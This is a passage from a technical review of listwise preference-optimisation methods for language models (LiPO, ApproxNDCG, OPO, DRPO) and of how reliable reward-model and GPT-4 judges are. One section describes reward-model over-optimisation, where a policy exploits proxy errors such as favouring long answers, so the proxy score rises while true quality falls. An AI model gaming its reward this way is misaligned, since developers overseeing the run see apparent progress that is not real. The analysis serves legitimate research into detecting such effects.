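DPO is slightly ahead of OPO under both reward models, but by much less than the sampling error of about 1.1 points. On AlpacaEval, OPO leads by 4.8 points, about 2.7 standard errors. If OPO had gained by exploiting ArmoRM's errors, its advantage should have been largest with ArmoRM as the judge, but it had no advantage there. However, DPO was trained on the same labels, so any benefit from matching ArmoRM's preferences may have raised both scores and cancelled out in the comparison.

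Comparing ArmoRM's win rates with the second reward model's avoids this cancellation. ArmoRM gave the trained policies lower win rates than the second reward model did for all eight training methods at both model sizes. We therefore see no sign that using the labeller as the judge inflated the win rates, although the two models may differ in how decisively they separate good responses from bad ones.

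The judges disagree more than their overall correlation suggests. Across the eight 7-billion-parameter policies, the second reward model's win rates correlate at 0.88 with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval. Nearly all of this correlation comes from one method, DPO trained on a single pair per prompt, which every judge ranks last, and the correlation drops to −0.01 when that method is excluded.

With that method removed, the two reward models still have a correlation of 0.83. This is mainly because both rank ApproxNDCG, another smooth version of NDCG, last among the remaining seven methods. GPT-4 ranks it in the middle. A second reward model from the same developer may therefore add little independent evidence. However, the prompts also differ between these judges, so some of the disagreement with GPT-4 may come from the prompts rather than the judge.

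### What happens when a policy over-optimises a reward model

Zhou and colleagues' correlations would be most misleading if the reward model's scores and human preferences moved in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues studied how this happens. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.

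Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. A developer with access only to the proxy would have seen steady progress and missed the decline.

Proxies with more parameters or more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

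Two kinds of error explain much of the gap between the scores. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. If the true value has variance $V_h$ and the noise has variance $V_e$, choosing responses whose proxy score is one point higher raises the expected true value by

$$\frac{V_h}{V_h+V_e}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the true value, two-thirds of each apparent gain is real. This kind of noise exaggerates gains but never reverses their direction. The smaller gains in GPT-4 win rate would fit this pattern, though GPT-4's judgments also contain errors.

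The second kind of error appears when the policy starts to write text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length even where extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues think errors like this cause most of the fall in the gold score.

Zhou and colleagues' training probably exploits the reward model's errors less than reinforcement learning does. The policy learns from labels on a fixed list and never receives a score for its own new responses, so it can't search for text that the reward model overrates. It can still learn errors already in the list, as in the length example above.

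### Why a reward model becomes less accurate

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the decline to a change in the data. A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses from the policy's starting model. No reward model of limited size can match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best fit for those pairs. As the policy changes, a different fit would be best for its new responses. Even unlimited pairs from the starting model wouldn't solve this.

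A toy problem illustrates the decay. The policy chooses a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units. At first, the reward model ranks pairs of points from the policy in the same order as the true reward. As the policy moves, the reward model's accuracy falls quickly, and the true reward rises and then falls.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same labelled pairs, but give more weight to the pairs that the current policy is likelier to write. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi_i$ the current policy, the weight on a pair is

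$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

In the toy problem, repeating this brings the policy close to the best possible one in three rounds. A 1-billion-parameter language model that summarises Reddit posts reached a win rate of 74% with this method, compared with 63% with ordinary PPO.

The language-model result is less direct evidence for the explanation. Such weights can vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become $10^{46}$ times less likely still keeps about 90% of its weight, so the retraining is close to ordinary retraining. The method also changes the KL penalty to keep the policy near its previous version instead of the starting model. In a comparison with one random seed, that change alone raised win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds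 of the improvement therefore came without correcting the reward model.

The same decay could affect a reward model used only as the judge. A checkpoint study would then compare early win rates from an accurate judge with late win rates from a less accurate one. A second judge would help most near the end of training, when the first would be least reliable.

Even small errors in the labels can matter. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves that a tiny change in rewards can abruptly switch the optimal policy when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose one reward model scores response A at 1.00 and response B at 1.02, and another reverses the scores. A policy that only maximises reward would always write B under the first model and A under the second. Xu also proves that rewarding randomness in the policy removes these jumps. A KL penalty has a similar effect. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference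 model that assigns both responses equal probability, the policy would write the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time.

### Length and agreement with people

A preference for long answers is an obvious error for a labeller and a judge to share. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. If DeBERTa has a similar bias, both NDCG and reward-model win rate could rise as the policy learns to write longer answers.

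Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4 which response was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", so its verdicts should count unnecessary length against a response. This makes GPT-4 a useful check on DeBERTa, but the two judges could disagree because their criteria differ, even if neither made a mistake.

For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Zhou and colleagues also report a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Their method scored higher than LiPO both with the adjustment (26.5% to 25.3%) and without it (19.6% to 18.9%), so length doesn't seem to explain the advantage. But this model's training labels came from UltraFeedback, whose quality scores come largely from GPT-4, and the benchmark's judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The labeller and the judge are related here too, though less closely than in the dialogue experiments.

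Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but those people judged only summaries. Zhou and colleagues used models as judges for all the win rates they report, as did Zhao and colleagues.

A small human study could test the main worry directly. People would compare responses from an early and a late checkpoint without knowing which was which. About 540 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 56% for the later checkpoint. If the reward-model win rate rose by twenty percentage points between those checkpoints but people showed no detectable preference, the reward model would be a poor judge for that run.

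### The case for a shared judge

Using the same model as labeller and judge makes a low win rate easier to interpret. If the models differ, the policy may have failed to learn from the labels, or it may have learned them well but the judge has different preferences. Sharing one model rules out the second explanation, so the win rate tests whether training reached its stated target.

For this reason, Ackermann and colleagues use one large reward model both to label their training pairs and to judge the trained policies. A smaller reward model learns from the labels and guides training. The large model takes the place of people, who would ideally do both the labelling and the judging. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 nano did both, and the corrected method again beat PPO, by 70% to 57%.

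Zhou and colleagues' checkpoint study in effect tests whether a policy that ranks stored responses more as DeBERTa does also writes responses that DeBERTa scores higher. They found that it does. This wasn't guaranteed, since Tang and colleagues also used one model both to label pairs and to judge win rate, and found little correlation between classification accuracy and win rate. Zhou and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that better ranking carries over to writing, but it can't establish that people would prefer the responses.

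Training on two sets of labels would separate the two questions. Reward models A and B would each label the same lists, and a separate policy would train on each set of labels. Both reward models would then judge both policies. These win rates are invented.

| Labels used in training | Win rate, judge A | Win rate, judge B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 72% | 78% |

Each judge gives an eight-point advantage to the policy trained on its own labels. This advantage comes from using the same judge for labelling and evaluation, and the rest of the improvement over the reference model remains when the judge changes. Repeating the comparison at every checkpoint would show whether NDCG computed from A's labels still tracks win rate when B is the judge. Both judges can evaluate the same stored responses, so the main extra work is the second training run.

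## When training on NDCG raises win rate

A metric that tracks win rate only loosely could still be a good training objective if raising it improves what the policy writes. In 2024, three research groups trained language models on approximations of NDCG, and all reported higher win rates than DPO on most of their tests. But their methods changed several things at once, and NDCG seems to account for only part of the gain.

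### Why NDCG has no useful gradient

Training moves a model's weights in the direction that improves the objective, so the objective has to respond to small changes in the weights. NDCG usually doesn't, because it depends only on the order of the responses. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model scores them 0.4, 0.6 and 0. B comes first, and NDCG is 0.829. Raising A's score to 0.59 changes neither the order nor NDCG. At 0.61, A overtakes B and NDCG jumps to 1. The gradient is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump.

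The way round this is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that resembles the metric. In the formulas below, $z_j$ is the model's score for response $j$, $s_j$ its label, $g_j = 2^{s_j}-1$ its gain and $q_j$ its rank by score. (Some letters differ from the papers' own, which already have other meanings here.)

### LambdaRank: weighted pairs

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, took a method called LambdaRank from web search. It keeps DPO's loss on pairs but multiplies each pair's loss by the amount DCG would change if the two responses swapped places:

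$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{s_i > s_j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(z_i-z_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |g_i-g_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+q_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+q_j)}\right|$$

In the example, the weight is 0.216 for A and B, 0.207 for B and C, and 0.131 for A and C. A and C differ most in gain, but they are at ranks 2 and 3, so swapping them would change DCG less than swapping either one with B. The weights change whenever the model's order changes. If every weight were 1, the loss would be ordinary DPO on all the pairs.

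The weights also account for the size of the gaps between labels, which most preference losses ignore. Liu and colleagues compare a list labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with one labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss based only on the correct order treats the two lists identically. Swapping the top two responses lowers NDCG by 0.17 on the first list and by 0.004 on the second, so LambdaRank hardly trains the model to separate responses that the labeller found almost equally good.

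### ApproxNDCG: smooth ranks

A response's rank is one plus the number of responses that score above it. ApproxNDCG replaces that count with a sum of sigmoids:

$$\hat q_j = 1+\sum_{i\neq j}\sigma\big(\kappa\,(z_i-z_j)\big)$$

Each sigmoid is close to 1 if response $i$ scores well above response $j$ and close to 0 if it scores well below. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharp the change is. With $\kappa = 5$, A's smooth rank is

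$$\hat q_A = 1+\sigma(5\times 0.2)+\sigma(5\times -0.4) = 1+0.731+0.119 = 1.85$$

| Response | Gain | Score | True rank | Smooth rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.85 |
| B | 0.414 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.83 |

Putting the smooth ranks into the NDCG formula gives 0.796, a little below the true 0.829. If A's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the true NDCG doesn't change, but the smooth version rises to 0.811, so its gradient can guide training.

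A sharper sigmoid approximates NDCG more accurately but is harder to train on. With $\kappa = 50$, the smooth NDCG matches the true value to three decimal places, but A's rank is more than 400 times less sensitive to the gap between A and B.

### NeuralNDCG: a soft permutation

Sorting a list is the same as multiplying it by a permutation matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if response $j$ belongs at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. NeuralNDCG, the surrogate in Zhao and colleagues' OPO, replaces each row with a set of weights that sum to one. For a list of $K$ responses,

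$$\hat P_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left[\frac{(K+1-2i)\,z_j-\sum_l |z_j-z_l|}{T}\right]$$

The softmax turns each row's numbers into positive weights. As the temperature $T$ falls towards zero, the matrix approaches the true permutation. With $T=1$, the three responses give this matrix.

| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
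| Column total | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The rows sum to one but the columns don't, so A's gain would count 1.13 times and C's only 0.88 times. The surrogate could then rise because a good response counted more than once, even if the order hadn't improved. Sinkhorn scaling corrects this by dividing the columns and the rows by their totals in turn until both sum to one. The surrogate is then

$$\text{NeuralNDCG} = \frac{1}{\text{DCG}_{\text{ideal}}}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\big[\text{scale}(\hat P)\,g\big]_i}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

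Without scaling, OPO's win rate on the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 64.3% to 57.3%, below the 60.8% of DPO trained on one pair per prompt.

### diffNDCG: a soft sorting network

Zhou and colleagues call their method direct ranking preference optimisation (DRPO). It uses an odd-even sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbours, not a neural network. The first layer compares positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. The next compares 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. After $K$ alternating layers, any list of $K$ items is in order.

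To make this smooth, the network swaps neighbours partially. If positions $j$ and $j+1$ hold scores $z_j$ and $z_{j+1}$, a share $h(z_{j+1}-z_j)$ of each moves to the other position, with

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{1}{16\kappa x} & \kappa x < -0.25\\[4pt] \kappa x+0.5 & -0.25\le \kappa x\le 0.25\\[4pt] 1-\dfrac{1}{16\kappa x} & \kappa x > 0.25 \end{cases}$$

The labels change in the same proportions as the scores. With $\kappa = 1$ and the responses stored in the order A, B, C, three swaps give these average labels.

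| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| After comparing 1 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| After comparing 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| After comparing 1 and 2 again | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

The first comparison has a score gap of 0.2, so 70% of B moves up and 70% of A moves down. Applying the usual gains and discounts to the last row gives a diffNDCG of 0.825. A partial swap only moves shares between two positions, so every response keeps a total weight of one and the method needs no Sinkhorn scaling.

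### Where DRPO's gain comes from

The 0.5-billion-parameter model's GPT-4 win rate was 42.8% with DRPO, 35.6% with LiPO and 28.3% with DPO. DRPO differs from LiPO in both its loss and its score, which is the per-token likelihood with a rank-based margin and a running average. In separate tests, Zhou and colleagues replaced the score with the log-ratio and the diffNDCG loss with a cross-entropy loss, which trains the soft permutation to match the correct one and gives every position equal importance.

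| GPT-4 win rate | Cross-entropy loss | diffNDCG loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio score | 29.0% | 38.3% |
| New score | 33.1% | 42.8% |

Changing the loss adds nine to ten points and changing the score adds four to five. The larger gain from the loss is weak evidence that NDCG is the main cause, because the cross-entropy loss is a weak baseline. With the log-ratio score and the same lists, DPO on all pairs reached 33.9%, LiPO 35.6% and diffNDCG 38.3%. The 2.7-point gap between diffNDCG and LiPO is smaller than the reported margin of error on either figure. With the reward model as judge, the two are nearly level at 53.9% and 53.7%. DRPO's lead over LiPO may therefore come mostly from the score.

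A fairer breakdown starts from DPO on one pair per prompt and makes one change at a time.

| Training | GPT-4 win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 28.3% | |
| DPO, all pairs from eight responses | 33.9% | 5.6 |
| diffNDCG instead of the DPO loss | 38.3% | 4.4 |
| New score instead of the log-ratio | 42.8% | 4.5 |

In this breakdown, the extra responses, the loss and the score each account for roughly a third of the gain. The reported margins are one to five points, so the exact shares mean little.

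PiRank, an older loss that also approximates NDCG, gives stronger evidence that the score matters. It reached only 26.1% with the log-ratio score, slightly worse than DPO, but 42.4% with the new score, about level with DRPO. With the log-ratio score, three losses built on NDCG (PiRank, LiPO and diffNDCG) ranged from 26% to 38%. One possible reason, which no experiment tests, is that PiRank relies on a softmax, whose gradient shrinks exponentially as the gap between two scores grows, while the gradient of $h$ shrinks only with the square of the gap. A badly misordered pair would then still have some influence under diffNDCG.

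The new score drops the reference model, divides by length and adds margins, and the ablations don't separate their effects. Its benefit also varies by setting, and it added only 3.1 points to DPO with two responses per prompt.

Two other results suggest that NDCG's form matters less than its motivation implies. The four discount functions compared earlier gave GPT-4 win rates that differed by less than the reported margins of about four to five points, and the steepest and gentlest discounts gave almost identical win rates, so how strongly the discount emphasized the top of the list had no detectable effect. Zhou and colleagues also report that every listwise method in their list-size comparison beat DPO even with two responses per prompt. Two responses make only one pair, so that advantage can't come from the structure of a longer list, although Zhou and colleagues take it as evidence for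 listwise training.

### OPO and the number of responses

Zhao and colleagues' comparison is closer to a test of the loss alone, because OPO uses the same log-ratio score as DPO. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with the pair-preference reward model as judge, OPO won 64.25% of comparisons with the reference model, DPO on all pairs won 63.82%, and ApproxNDCG won 61.46%. The standard error is about 1.1 points, so the difference between OPO and all-pairs DPO is too small to distinguish them. The gap was larger on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, where the win rates were 61.6% for OPO and 57.2% for DPO.

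The number of responses per prompt had a larger effect than the choice between OPO and DPO. Going from two responses to eight raised the pair-preference win rate by 3.1 points for all-pairs DPO and 2.3 points for OPO. SLiC was the only one of the six loss functions compared that did worse with eight responses, and the drop was slight.

The effect was much bigger with the 7-billion-parameter model. DPO trained on a single pair had a win rate of 71.9%, while the seven methods that used all eight responses had win rates between 82.0% and 85.3%. Some of this difference may come from more computation, because training took about three and a half hours on single pairs and about twelve on lists of eight. Training single-pair DPO for the same twelve hours would be a useful control.

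Length may also explain part of OPO's lead with the larger model. On AlpacaEval, OPO's responses were on average 35% longer than the reference model's and 6% longer than all-pairs DPO's.

Other ablations changed the metric. Using the label directly as the gain, instead of $2^s-1$, lowered the win rate from 64.3% to 63.5%, a difference within sampling error. Computing NDCG only on the top four positions lowered it to 61.9%, which suggests that the top of the list was not what mattered most.

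In the 2025 revision of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report that training on NDCG also improves ranking accuracy more than training on Bradley-Terry losses does, but better ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a higher win rate.

### Why a closer approximation may do worse

Zhao and colleagues found that win rate tended to fall as they lowered the temperature and the surrogate NeuralNDCG came closer to true NDCG. They suggest two reasons. A list often contains several good responses with similar labels, and forcing them into a strict order may push some of the good ones down. A closer approximation also has more flat regions, where the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing.

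The flat regions follow from the formulas. ApproxNDCG did best with $\kappa = 25$ and $\beta = 0.1$. At those settings, a pair whose log-ratios are 4 apart in the wrong order has almost no gradient, while DPO with the same $\beta$ would weight that pair more heavily than at the start of training. The claim about good responses is harder to assess because the paper doesn't report how their likelihoods changed.

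A simpler explanation is also that halving OPO's temperature is the same as doubling $\beta$, because its score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio and its loss therefore depends only on $\beta/T$. ApproxNDCG likewise depends only on $\kappa\beta$. The next table gives pair-preference win rates for several values of $\beta$, with $T$ and $\kappa$ fixed.

| $\beta$ | DPO, all pairs | OPO | ApproxNDCG |
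|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.2% | 59.6% | 55.6% |
| 0.05 | 62.1% | 63.9% | 58.7% |
| 0.1 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 61.5% |
| 0.5 | 56.1% | 58.4% | 58.7% |

A higher $\beta$ makes OPO and ApproxNDCG approximate NDCG more closely, but both do worse when $\beta$ is too high. So does all-pairs DPO, which doesn't approximate NDCG. A high $\beta$ makes each of these losses flatten out after a smaller change in the log-ratios, so the policy may stop learning too soon. These experiments can't separate that effect from any harm caused by NDCG's shape.

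### NDCG's weights on their own

LambdaRank allows a cleaner test because removing its weights leaves all-pairs DPO with the same lists and the same score. All three groups ran this comparison.

| Study | Model | Judge | Equal weights | NDCG weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, summaries | T5, 0.8B | PaLM 2 | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, dialogue | T5, 0.8B | PaLM 2 | 44.8% | 47.9% |
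| Liu and colleagues, summaries | T5, 11B | PaLM 2 | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, dialogue | T5, 11B | PaLM 2 | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen1.5, 0.5B | GPT-4 | 33.9% | 35.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen1.5, 1.8B | GPT-4 | 56.2% | 63.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2, 0.5B | Pair-preference model | 63.8% | 62.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2, 0.5B | GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 58.7% |
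| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral, 7B | Pair-preference model | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral, 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 82.8% | 86.1% |

NDCG weights do better in eight of the ten rows, with a median gain of about 1.5 points. Many of the differences are within sampling error, and some rows share a model, but the pattern suggests a small real benefit.

The most encouraging evidence is a human evaluation by Liu and colleagues, in which raters chose the best of three responses, one each from LiPO, all-pairs DPO and DPO with the Plackett-Luce loss. For summaries, raters chose LiPO's 40% of the time, all-pairs DPO's 19% and the Plackett-Luce model's 16%, with ties making up the rest. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. LiPO's advantage was larger than PaLM 2's judgments would suggest, at least for summaries.

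Training on lists doesn't always help. In the same study, a model trained with a softmax loss over the whole list had a dialogue win rate of only 28.9%, far below all-pairs DPO. Training on lists can also help without NDCG. *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* reports that a Plackett-Luce version of DPO consistently beat pairwise DPO for image generation.

### When raising the proxy raises the target

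A short calculation gives the conditions under which training on a smooth NDCG should help. Let $w(y)$ again be the chance that the judge prefers $y$ to a fresh response from the reference model. One small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the surrogate changes the policy's win rate on that prompt by approximately

$$\Delta W \approx \eta\sum_{j=1}^{K} c_j\;\text{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(w(y),\,S(y,y_j)\big)$$

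Here $c_j$ is how strongly the surrogate pushes the likelihood of listed response $y_j$ up or down. $S(y,y_j)$ is the dot product of the gradients of the two responses' log-likelihoods, and it measures how much raising the likelihood of $y_j$ also raises that of $y$. So making a listed response more likely improves win rate if the new responses that become more likely with it are better than the ones that become less likely.

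At the start of training, ApproxNDCG with the log-ratio score closely approximates training on win rate if the starting model wrote the lists and each label is the target judge's average probability of preferring that response to the others. All the log-ratios are zero at that point, so every smooth rank is the same and $c_j$ is proportional to the response's gain minus the average gain on its list. Because gains are nearly linear in the labels, the update averaged over many lists is almost the gradient of win rate. How long this lasts, and whether it holds at all, depends on the lists, the labels and how far the policy has moved.

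**Training on NDCG may work better when the listed responses resemble the policy's own.** Pushing unfamiliar responses up or down may have little effect on what the policy writes, or the wrong effect. Liu and colleagues sampled all eight responses from the starting model, although at a reduced temperature. Zhou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used responses mostly from other models and still improved win rate, so an exact match isn't necessary. No one seems to have trained the same NDCG loss on both kinds of list. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who found that offline training on pairs worked better when the starting model had written at least one of the two responses.

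Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, sampling new responses from the current policy, which would keep the lists close to what the policy produces throughout training. But a developer who is already generating and judging new responses can follow the gradient of win rate directly, as *Ordinal Credit Assignment* does, and has less reason to train on NDCG.

**Labels that match the target judgement.** If the labeller and the target judge disagree about which responses are better, some of the $c_j$ have the wrong sign. A step that raises NDCG can then lower win rate, as in the earlier example of a reward model that overrates long responses. Liu and colleagues' human evaluation is the best evidence that labels can be good enough, because their labeller had learned from human preferences and the gains also appeared when human raters judged the responses.

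Even accurate labels may not reflect every user's preferences. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, criticize DPO-style methods for implicitly assuming a single fixed preference. Giving each response in a list only one label relies on the same assumption, so when users want different things, NDCG computed from those labels can rise while win rate falls for some users.

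**Limited drift.** The training gradient closely matches the win-rate gradient only at the start. As the log-ratios spread out, the loss pushes less on confidently ordered pairs, even where making the better response more common would still raise win rate. The policy also generates fewer responses like those on the lists. Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models give indirect evidence that too much drift is harmful. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.01, which lets the log-ratios spread further before the loss flattens, cut the pair-preference win rate from 85.0% to 73.2% for OPO and from 85.3% to 72.7% for all-pairs DPO. Win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo changed much less (from 87.5% to 84.5% for OPO), and the paper gives no KL divergences, so it is unclear how far the policies moved.

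**Early stopping on measured win rate.** Once NDCG is the training objective, a rise in NDCG on the training lists mainly shows that the optimiser works, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. In Chen and colleagues' DPO runs, win rate fell while ranking accuracy was still rising. For every method they compared, Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to their reward model. Their results therefore come from training with NDCG's weights and stopping on win rate, and might have been worse if they had kept the checkpoint with the highest NDCG. The same reward model had also labelled the lists, but LiPO also won in comparisons judged by PaLM 2 and by human raters, neither of which was used to choose checkpoints.
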